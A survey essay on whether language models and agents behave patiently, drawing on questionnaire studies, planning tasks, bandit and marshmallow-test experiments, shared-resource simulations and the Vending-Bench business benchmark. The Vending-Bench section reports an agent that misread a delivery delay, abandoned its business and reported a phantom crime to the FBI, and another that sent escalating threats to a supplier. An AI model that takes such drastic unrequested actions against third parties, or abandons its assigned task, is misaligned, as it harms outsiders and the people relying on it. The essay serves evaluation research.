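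GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on the format. When the prompt gave prices as points per unit of payment, instead of units per point, the score fell to 0.884 and the model almost stopped moving points towards the date with the better rate. When it had to pick one of 11 ready-made divisions, the score was 0.908. People also became less consistent in these formats, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model relies on common patterns in text, such as an equal split or "all or nothing". This may be why GPT-3.5 appeared so consistent in this experiment, while its choices mostly did not respond to interest in Goli and Singh's two-option questions, which are closer to the 11-option version.

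### Can models work out the best plan?

A model's plan reveals its time preference only if the model can find the best plan for that preference. *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis* (Hao and Xie, 2025) tested this ability by giving five models the preference to use. Each model played a middle-aged worker in a Chinese city deciding how much to spend before and after retirement. The worker had savings of about 141,600 units, future earnings of 958,200 and a retirement income of 244,100, and could earn 48.6 percent interest between the two periods. The prompt gave a utility function with σ = 2 and a discount factor of β = 0.818, equivalent to about 0.99 a year over 20 years.

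Under the Euler equation, optimal retirement spending is √(0.818 × 1.486), or 1.10, times spending before retirement. The best plan is therefore to spend about 726,000 before retirement and 800,000 after it. Each model tried the problem 16 times.

| Model | Answers within 5% of the best plan | Average error | Average distance from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 7% | 2% |
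| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 31% | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 erred mostly by leaving money unspent. This isn't saving for the future, because the worker never spends the money at any age. Forgetting the interest would have this effect, since a worker who did so would plan to spend 618,000 in retirement instead of 800,000 and leave about a tenth of their lifetime resources unused. When Hao and Xie removed the utility function and asked for a decision based on "gut feeling", the models left even more unspent.

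Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the mistakes in *STEER-ME*, a benchmark of microeconomics problems. In 36 percent of its wrong answers about consumption smoothing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discounted two years of future income as if it all arrived after one year. Another common mistake was using a simpler Euler equation that ignores the curvature of utility. GPT-4o did this 43 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent.

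A model that ignores the curvature of utility can appear extremely patient. In Hao and Xie's problem, leaving out the curvature parameter σ would make retirement spending 1.22 times as high as earlier spending, instead of 1.10 times. A researcher who knew that σ was 2 and assumed this plan was optimal would infer a β of 0.99 for the whole 20 years, although the prompt specified 0.818.

Raman and colleagues also found that the models did much better on these problems when they could see the multiple-choice options while reasoning, which suggests they weren't always deriving the answer. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, was the most accurate on every topic it attempted. The mistakes are therefore better evidence about ordinary models from 2024 than about current ones.

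### Holding out for a better wage

Cook and colleagues, a group at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford University, measured patience with a job-search task from a 1970 model by the economist John McCall. Each day, an unemployed person receives one job offer at a wage w. They can accept it and earn w every day from then on, or refuse it, collect a benefit b for that day and see a new offer the next day. A patient searcher should be choosy, because a better wage raises their earnings for a long time.

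Accepting is worth w + βw + β²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − β). The value of refusing doesn't depend on today's offer, so the searcher should accept any wage above some threshold w*. At the threshold, accepting and refusing are worth the same:

w*/(1 − β) = b + β × E[max(w, w*)]/(1 − β)

E is the average over tomorrow's possible offers. Rearranging gives

β/(1 − β) = (w* − b)/E[max(w − w*, 0)]

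The numerator on the right is the daily income that a searcher gives up by refusing w*. The denominator is the average amount by which tomorrow's offer will exceed w*, counting worse offers as zero. If offers are spread evenly between $0 and $200 and the benefit is $50, a threshold of $100 implies a β of 0.67, and a threshold of $150 implies 0.94. In Cook and colleagues' version, the searcher also has a chance of dying each day, so the formula gives β multiplied by the daily chance of survival.

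Cook and colleagues asked models about each offer on a list separately, without putting them through an actual search. They looked for a threshold in the yes and no answers and solved for β. They varied the benefit, the wages and the risk of death, and also used two other wordings, in which the model sells a good or a financial asset for regular payments.

The table gives the number of scenarios in which each model had a clear threshold and the share of those thresholds that no β can explain. The last two columns are calculated from the study's regressions, for a scenario with average terms in which the average offer is above the benefit.

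| Model | Clear thresholds | No β fits | β, job wording | β, asset wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 40% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 32% | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 56% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 18% | 0.44 | 0.96 |
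| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | nearly all | – | – |

If all the models faced the same scenarios, OLMo 2 and Mistral v0.3 had no clear threshold in most of them. Where a threshold existed but no β fitted, it was often because the threshold was below the benefit. The model would have given up its benefit for a permanent job that paid less, which even the most impatient searcher should refuse.

Taken literally, the other thresholds imply extreme impatience. A period in the job wording is one day, so at a β of 0.8, $80 due in 60 days is worth about a hundredth of a cent today. None of the discount rates estimated from single choices is nearly that high. The model was also instructed to maximize its lifetime income, so it should have discounted only for the risk of death.

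A simple rule, such as accepting any wage above the average, could produce the same numbers. A model that followed this rule would not be weighing the future, but the formula would still give it a β. With normally distributed offers, that β is between 0.2 and 0.8 when the average wage is 0.1 to 1.6 standard deviations above the benefit, and no β fits when the average wage is below the benefit.

The regressions give this idea some support. Every model's threshold rose strongly with the average wage. Only OLMo 2's threshold changed measurably with the risk of death, and it rose, although a searcher who may die sooner should be less choosy. The other models' lack of a measurable response isn't conclusive, because a very impatient searcher would also have little reason to react to that risk. The thresholds of Gemma 3 and the two Mistral Small models also rose strongly with the benefit, so these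 models were doing more than comparing the offer with the average.

Cook and colleagues had expected impatience because developers train assistants to satisfy users quickly, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. They suspect that knowledge of the McCall model affected the answers, since many of the language models recognized it, and they wrote the other two wordings to disguise it. Compared with the asset wording, the job wording made four of the seven language models with a usable β look more patient and two look less patient.

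They then tried to change β with steering vectors, one for patience and one for risk tolerance. Neither worked reliably. The risk vector moved Phi 4's β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Giving the models personas made no meaningful difference. If the thresholds came mainly from a rule about average wages, a patience vector might have had little effect on them.

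### A lifetime of saving advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot, then ask it how much to spend in the coming year and how to invest their savings. The researchers simulated what would happen to people who followed such advice for life.

They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, with random changes in pay, job losses and investment returns. For each year of each life, they took a message written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the advice into dollar amounts. The simulated person followed the advice exactly, and the outcome became the starting point for the next year. In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax spent $44,378 and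 saved $17,845. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years, so its advice could form a sensible lifetime plan only if the separate answers happened to be consistent with one another.

Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas over a fifth of the survey respondents in every age group had less. By retirement at 65, the simulated people typically had over $1 million.

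Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would lead an optimal planner to build up wealth similar to the model's and hold a similar share of it in stocks. The best fit was a β of 1.034 a year and a risk aversion of 5.3. A β above 1 means that later spending counts for more than present spending, and at 1.034, spending 30 years from now counts 2.7 times as much as spending today. Results were similar for two other models, with a β of 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

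The spending GPT-5.2 recommended closely followed income, whereas an optimal planner would smooth consumption. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even though they had sizable savings. The optimal planner draws on those savings and hardly cuts spending. With a risk aversion of 5.3, halving someone's spending makes an extra dollar about 39 times as valuable to them (2^5.3 ≈ 39), so no plausible discount factor justifies leaving the savings alone.

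### Impatience, rules of thumb or miscalculation?

Impatience can't explain this advice, because an impatient person with savings would spend them, especially after losing a job. Rules of thumb from financial writing explain more of it. In the simulation, 31 percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and 34 percent of the amounts were multiples of $5,000. After retirement, more than 98 percent of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of savings, in line with the "4 percent rule" many financial advisers use. The optimal planner almost always withdraws more. A retiree who follows the rule may die with a large fortune and look extremely patient, even though the withdrawals didn't come from weighing present against future spending.

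Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5.2 may recommend too much saving to compensate for people's tendency to save less than advised. That could explain the high β, but not the advice to halve spending after a job loss.

The setup might also have limited GPT-5.2, which ran with low reasoning effort, had to reply in 200 words or fewer, and received few figures in many of the messages. When the researchers added all the figures and asked directly for dollar amounts, the share of saving rates that were multiples of 10 percent fell from 31 to 19 percent. But the drop in spending after a job loss barely changed, so missing figures don't explain that drop.

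A more academic prompt made a larger difference. It gave the person's full financial situation, set out assumptions about taxes, investment returns and pensions, and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. With this prompt, recommended spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and retirees used more of their savings. The best-fitting β was 0.990, which gives spending 30 years away 0.74 times the weight of spending today, down from 2.7 times. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have learned the principle of consumption smoothing but not to apply it fully to an ordinary user's question.

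The model probably didn't calculate the optimum with either prompt. The optimal plan depends on seven quantities, including age, savings and past earnings, and finding it takes a computer program. To test whether the model can find it, researchers could specify β in the life-cycle task, as Hao and Xie did for two periods, and let the model write and run code. If its plans then matched the optimum for each β, its advice to ordinary users would reflect rules of thumb rather than an inability to plan.

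## Do agents wait when a task unfolds step by step?

An agent waiting for a reward has to choose to keep waiting at every step, and one lapse can end the wait, whereas a model answering a questionnaire has to choose the later payment only once. An agent with a 1 percent chance of giving in at each of 20 steps will give in at some point about 18 percent of the time, even though it would look almost perfectly patient on any single question.

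### A marshmallow test for agents

In an experiment published in 1972, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues let children have a treat at once or a better one if they waited. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) gave a similar choice to agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. At each step, the agent read how many minutes had passed and replied "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating at any minute earned one point and ended the run, while waiting all 20 minutes earned two points.

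The experiment tested 19,200 agents, in groups of six, under 64 conditions. The conditions combined four age settings (child, adult, senior or no age), four settings for how much the agent liked sweets, two rules about self-questioning, and whether agents could see what the rest of their group did. About 12.5 percent of the agents ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity, and another 11.6 percent ate it later. The other 75.9 percent waited until the end.

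An agent with a fixed discount curve would eat at the first opportunity or not at all. Eating always earns one point, while the wait for two points gets shorter every minute, so an agent willing to wait 20 minutes should be even more willing to wait the last 10. The agents that ate at once may have been following a steep discount curve, but those that waited and then gave in were not following any fixed curve.

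Most of the agents that ate did so early. The restricted mean waiting time, which counts agents that never ate as having waited 19 minutes, was 14.8 minutes. The agents that never ate contribute 0.759 × 19, or 14.4 minutes, to that average. The remaining 0.4 minutes come from the agents that ate, so they waited less than two minutes on average (0.4 / 0.241 ≈ 1.7). Manakina and colleagues also report a median time to eating of about 14.8 minutes, but that can't be a true median because three quarters of the agents never ate.

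Lapses became rarer over the 20 minutes, perhaps because each agent could see its own earlier answers. After several replies of "I wait", an agent might be repeating itself rather than showing patience.

#### What made agents give in?

Manakina and colleagues compared the conditions by estimating the hazard, which is the chance that an agent eats in a given minute if it has waited until then. They express differences in hazard as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a hazard of 1 percent has odds of about 0.01. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one condition as in the other.

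| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Can't see the group | Can see the group | 0.78 |
| Must question itself | May question itself | 1.42 |
| Likes sweets | Craves sweets | 0.28 |
| No instruction about sweets | Craves sweets | 0.19 |
| Neutral about sweets | Craves sweets | 0.03 |
| Child | Adult | 66.3 |
| Senior | Adult | 7.55 |

Personas had by far the largest effects. If an agent with an adult persona had a 1 percent chance of eating in a given minute, an otherwise identical agent with a child persona would have a 40 percent chance.

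Agents that could see their group were more likely to give in, but only slightly fewer of them waited to the end (75.4 percent, against 76.3 percent of agents that couldn't see their group). Manakina and colleagues interpret this as social influence. However, their statistical model doesn't include how many of an agent's peers had already eaten, so the model can't establish that agents were copying each other.

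Every agent had a tool for asking itself questions before it answered. Of the agents required to use it, 74.1 percent lasted to the end, compared with 77.6 percent of those that could choose whether to use it. Almost two thirds of this gap appeared at the first decision. Manakina and colleagues had expected the requirement to help agents wait, and they suggest that the questions drew attention to the temptation. The questions might also have reminded agents of their personas, but that can't fully explain the gap, because agents required to use the tool did worse even when the prompt contained no persona.

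When the prompt gave neither an age nor a feeling about sweets, nearly all the agents waited. Much of the impatience therefore came from role-play, as it did when models answered questionnaires in character. An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets may eat the marshmallow because such a child would.

Agents without personas almost always waited, but this isn't strong evidence of patience either. Waiting doubled the reward and had no downside for the agents, and the marshmallow test is so famous that the model's training data probably shows which choice people admire. A late reward of 1.1 points would have been a harder test.

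### Greedy choices

In the marshmallow test, an agent only has to wait, but in many other tasks it has to pass up the option that looks best now in order to learn something or reach a better position.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own average, which the agent can learn only by pressing that button. An untried button might give smaller rewards than a familiar one, but if it gives larger ones, the agent can keep pressing it for the rest of the task.

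In one experiment, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters chose which button to press over 50 steps. With ten buttons and chain-of-thought, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. Without chain-of-thought, all three tried about 25 percent. After around ten steps, the models mostly stopped exploring and kept pressing the best button they had found.

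The smallest model also tended to repeat itself. When one button appeared many times in its context, the model chose that button 96 percent of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14 percent of the time. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shares some of this habit, that would help explain why agents in the marshmallow test rarely gave in after the first few minutes.

An impatient agent would explore too little, because the benefits of exploring come later. But so would a patient agent that didn't realize what it could learn. To find out whether the model understood the problem, Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to use a near-optimal algorithm called UCB. UCB scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the agent has tried less often. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and press the highest-scoring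 button.

The model's calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. When they did, it pressed that button in only 21 percent of cases, and in 58 percent it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". The gap is hard to attribute to a preference for early rewards, since the model had been told to follow the scores and had just calculated them.

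#### Training agents to explore

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and actions that lead to higher rewards. The share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. The model also became less likely to copy the most common action in its context.

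More direct methods worked better. Giving the model an extra point during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent. Training on examples of UCB's choices brought the model's results close to UCB's. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model also came close to UCB when the researchers made it try every button at the start. The main problem for these models was therefore failing to collect information, since they could use it well once they had it.

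Training also helped in tic-tac-toe, where a good move depends on what the opponent can do next. The smallest model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. These results show that training can improve choices with delayed consequences, but they don't show that it makes a model value later rewards more. The models are small and date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be quite different in current models.

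### First moves that close off the goal

Greedy choices do more damage when the agent can't undo them. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied "myopic traps", their term for first moves that look good but put the goal out of reach or much farther away.

The agents answered questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts. One link might lead from a film to its director, and the next from the director to a birthplace. Every graph contained a route to the right answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

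To find the traps, Wang and colleagues first scored each opening move by how promising it looked as a single step. They then used the full graph to check whether the answer was still reachable after that move and, if so, how long the shortest route was. A move counted as a trap if it had one of the best scores but left the agent much worse off than some other move. They also made sure every question had at least one safe opening move.

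They compared four ways of choosing a move:

- The single-step method takes the move with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes, but still ranks them by their immediate scores.
- Simple look-ahead follows each possible move for two steps before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has a language model judge each route as a whole. It uses these judgments to rate the opening moves, takes one step, and then plans again.

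| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Simple look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search considers more routes than the single-step method, but it fell into more traps, so considering more routes doesn't help if the agent judges them by the wrong standard. The first move also mattered a lot. When Wang and colleagues forced every method to start with a correct move, the methods did about equally well. All of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

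Averaged over four models and two kinds of agent, accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher with FLARE than with the single-step method on each of three question sets. On the hardest set, it was 71.8 percent with FLARE and 59.8 percent with the single-step method. With one kind of agent, the small Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE scored 73.9 percent, higher than GPT-4o's 68.6 percent using the single-step method.

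The single-step method can't take the future into account, and a trap is by definition a move with one of the best immediate scores. The 55.6 percent trap rate therefore doesn't mean that language models are short-sighted more than half the time. Wang and colleagues treat this method as a model of step-by-step reasoning, but a language model can also think several moves ahead in its chain-of-thought.

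The FLARE paper also argues that better reasoning alone can't replace explicit planning. Its results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, support this only weakly. FLARE completed 77.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.3 percent for a standard step-by-step agent. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4 percent, so training seems able to provide much of the same benefit.

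The benefit of looking ahead is also limited by how far the agent looks. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that looks k steps ahead will, in some H-step tasks, miss at least (H − 1)/(k + 1) of the largest possible rewards, rounded down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 101-step task could miss 25 of them.

The agent succeeded only by reaching the right answer, so none of these traps offered an early payoff. An agent that fell into one had failed to foresee the consequences, a mistake that even a perfectly patient agent could make.

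### Does the model know which move is better?

An agent might make a bad move because it lacks information about the consequences, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by examining the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The agents worked on two tasks. In Grid, an agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five map. It can see only the four neighboring cells, but its prompt records everything it has found so far. In WebShop, an agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a request, and it scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well the product fits.

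Luo and colleagues measured how good an action was differently in each task. In Grid, they used the shortest remaining distance to the goal, based on what the agent knew of the map and treating unknown cells as open. In WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times after clicking on each product and averaged the final rewards. They trained linear probes to predict from the model's internal activity which action was better and compared the predictions with the model's choices.

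The table shows how often the probe was right when the model chose wrongly. The last two columns show results with and without the steering method described below. Results are measured as the share of maps solved in Grid and the average reward in WebShop.

| Task and model | Probe right, choice wrong | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
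| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The opposite case, a correct choice with a wrong probe, was much rarer, at less than 2 percent of decisions in Grid and 8 to 13 percent in WebShop. In Grid, the probes also did well when an obstacle made the direct route a bad choice, so they weren't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

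But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model had worked out which action was better. Luo and colleagues trained the probes on the right answers, and a probe may combine information that the model itself never combines. For example, it may work out the better action from the map, which the model's activity does contain. Another probe reconstructed all 25 cells of the map correctly in 72 to 80 percent of cases.

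Steering gives some evidence that the models can use this information. Adding the probe's direction to the models' activity had little consistent effect on their choices. Luo and colleagues got better results with a vector based on how activity normally changes when one action becomes better than another. When they used the probe to decide which action to favor and this vector to push the models towards it, all three models improved on both tasks.

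Part of the improvement may come from how the system used the probe. The system favored the action the probe indicated, and in Grid it also substituted that action for moves into known obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that the model's activity contains enough information to improve its choices, but it doesn't show that the model had already identified the right move and failed to act on it.

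In Grid, the agents often failed by going back and forth between the same cells. Qwen2.5-7B did this on 81 percent of maps. Going back and forth brings no early reward, so this failure isn't impatience.

The WebShop results also show that an agent can wait too long. Over all 1,502 tasks, Qwen2.5-32B earned an average reward of 0.293, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B earned 0.509. The larger model often kept browsing until it ran out of steps. It bought something in 51.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 76.0 percent for the smaller model. Doubling the step limit raised the larger model's share only to 52.8 percent, so more time did little to fix its failure to stop searching.

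### When agents share a resource

When several agents draw on the same resource, each agent's future payoff also depends on what the others do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simulation called GovSim. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The remaining fish double every month up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below five tons. The agents each decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk.

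Each agent gets 120 tons over a year if they all catch 10 tons a month, but only 20 tons if they empty the lake in the first month. Most of the models did roughly the latter. Across the three scenarios, GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent. GPT-4 did so in only 6.7 percent, and most of the smaller models never did.

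Impatience probably doesn't explain why the agents empty the lake. For the five agents deciding as a group, emptying it would be the best plan only if they valued next month's fish at most half as much as this month's. GPT-4's choices between tokens in the study by Goli and Singh imply that a payoff keeps more than 80% of its value when delayed by two months, which is far more patience than the group would need to preserve the lake.

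But a single agent can't preserve the lake. If the other four take everything they can, an agent that holds back catches less now and gains nothing later. A patient agent that expects the others to overfish may therefore overfish too.

Piatti and colleagues think the main problem was poor foresight. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. The sentence did the calculation for the agents and may have suggested a limit they could all follow, without telling them to care more about the future. Models that more often chose sustainable amounts in a separate test, without a group, also did much better in the simulation (R² = 0.92). But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that foresight made the difference.

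Coordination also matters. Among the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22 percent more when they couldn't talk. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, also ran GovSim without communication, comparing two sets of reasoning steps. In the first, each agent predicted what the others would do. In the second, each agent used the situation and its own role to work out how to divide the resource. The second set nearly doubled the total catch, from 207 to 400, without any instruction to be patient.

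#### Do these groups behave as if they were impatient?

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of newer models against calculated discount factors. In each group, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve that partly refilled every round. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity running, and the agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

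All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet their combined demand. When demand exceeded the refill rate by 10 or 20 percent, they drew the reserve down too far and had less electricity later. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, even agents that cared only about themselves would have preserved it. The actual results looked more like those calculated for agents that gave less weight to later rounds, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers".

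The agents could have produced nearly the same result by requesting what they needed each night, without weighing later rounds. When demand was 1.2 times the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate. Individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48, so the rule fits some better than others. But the match in the average suggests that here, as in the job-search task, a discount factor can fit choices that come from a simple rule.

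#### Laws with a delayed cost

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round to survive.

When there was enough fish for everyone, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, and groups with laws succeeded in only 2.5 percent of runs. Extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, and every successful group got there by removing members. A starting reserve of 100 units also raised it to 27.5 percent, mostly without removals. The same agents looked much more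 far-sighted when they had savings to share.

Rehm also held repeated votes on one law that removed a member. It passed 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and 55 percent of the time when it would happen in a later round. The agents accepted a later cost more readily than an immediate one, as discounting would predict, but the two versions also had different previews. The preview of the immediate version named the agent who would have to leave, while the preview of the delayed version showed no effects. Rehm concludes that both the timing and the naming affected the votes, so time preference can't account for the whole difference.

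## What happens when an agent runs a business for a year?

An agent that runs a business for a year makes thousands of decisions, whereas each agent in the experiments above made at most a few dozen. Most of these decisions are easy, but they depend on one another. For example, an order placed on Monday earns nothing unless the agent puts the goods on sale when they arrive. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine to find out whether models can keep making such decisions correctly over a long period.

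### A day at the vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. Operating the machine cost $2 a day, and an agent went bankrupt if it couldn't pay this fee ten days in a row.

Each morning, the agent learned what customers had bought and whether it had new email. It could then check its balance and stock, search the web for wholesalers, and email one of them an order. GPT-4o wrote the wholesaler's reply, using real information about the company. The goods reached the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent got an email when they arrived. A second agent, which stood in for a human worker, moved goods from storage to the machine, set prices and collected cash. Each action took from five minutes to five hours of simulated time, and the agent could end the day at any time.

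Sales depended mainly on price. For each product, GPT-4o set a reference price, a normal level of sales, and how strongly demand reacted to price. The simulation then adjusted sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products in the machine.

The task's intertemporal choices are easy. Suppose a can costs $1 and sells for $1.50 two weeks later. An agent would refuse that trade only if it valued money due in two weeks at less than two thirds of money now. The discount rates that researchers have estimated from models' choices between two payments are all much lower than that.

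The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, but it had a scratchpad and two other places to store notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's net worth, which included cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price. The table shows some of the results.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average day sales stopped |
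|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | still selling on day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Only one person provided the human comparison. That person had no earlier experience of the task, worked for five hours, and made about $5 a day over 67 simulated days. By a rough calculation, o3-mini made less than $4 a day and finished ahead only because its runs lasted longer.

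Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better than the person on average, but its results varied widely between runs. In its best run, it tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that weekends were busier, while in its worst it sold nothing.

Even the best run did well partly because unsold goods counted towards its net worth, and the agent kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from storage. If only cash had counted, this run would have made a loss. Only one run, a different one, ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

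### From a late delivery to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent wrongly believed an order had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. The second agent reported errors because the goods weren't there. Backlund and Petersson found the same mistake behind most of the failures. A supplier's email gives an expected delivery date, and the agent looks for the goods that morning, but they arrive later in the day.

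The agent then mistakenly thought that ten days without sales would end the run, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives about a critical system failure, and announced that it was closing the business.

The simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent took this for theft and reported it to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It replied to an automatic prompt to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement. Later it declared the business physically non-existent, and its final message was blank. By its own count, the agent had lost $24 and still had $476.

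Waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem. Instead, the agent gave up all its future sales for no early payoff, which we might call impatience only in the everyday sense.

Other models also broke down after similar mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery only once, too early. After the goods had arrived, it accused the supplier of keeping its money, in emails whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent started writing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from one breakdown. After hundreds of useless messages, it used the date on a delivery email to work out that the goods had come after it tried to stock them, and it started selling again.

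#### Did the agents run out of memory?

Filling up the context window, the text a model can see at one time, does not seem to explain why agents lose track. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each of nine models filled its window with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

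Nine averages are only weak evidence against the idea that the models failed simply because their input had become too long, and they don't rule out forgetting. Once the window is full, old messages drop out, so an agent that fails 51 days later may be missing something it needs. Notes are supposed to prevent this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never read back any of the long summaries it wrote itself every day.

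Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee, which should have made the business easier to run. But GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. This waiting shouldn't be counted as patience, because the agent was idle.

### A harder year

*Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but fixes the length at one year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent by quoting absurd prices or changing the terms after a deal. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

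Andon Labs now tells the agent in the prompt that only the money in its account at the end of the year counts towards its score. Unsold stock no longer adds to the score, so an agent should run down its stock in the final weeks.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. On the September leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs fitted a line through the successive record holders and found that the record rose by $822 a month.

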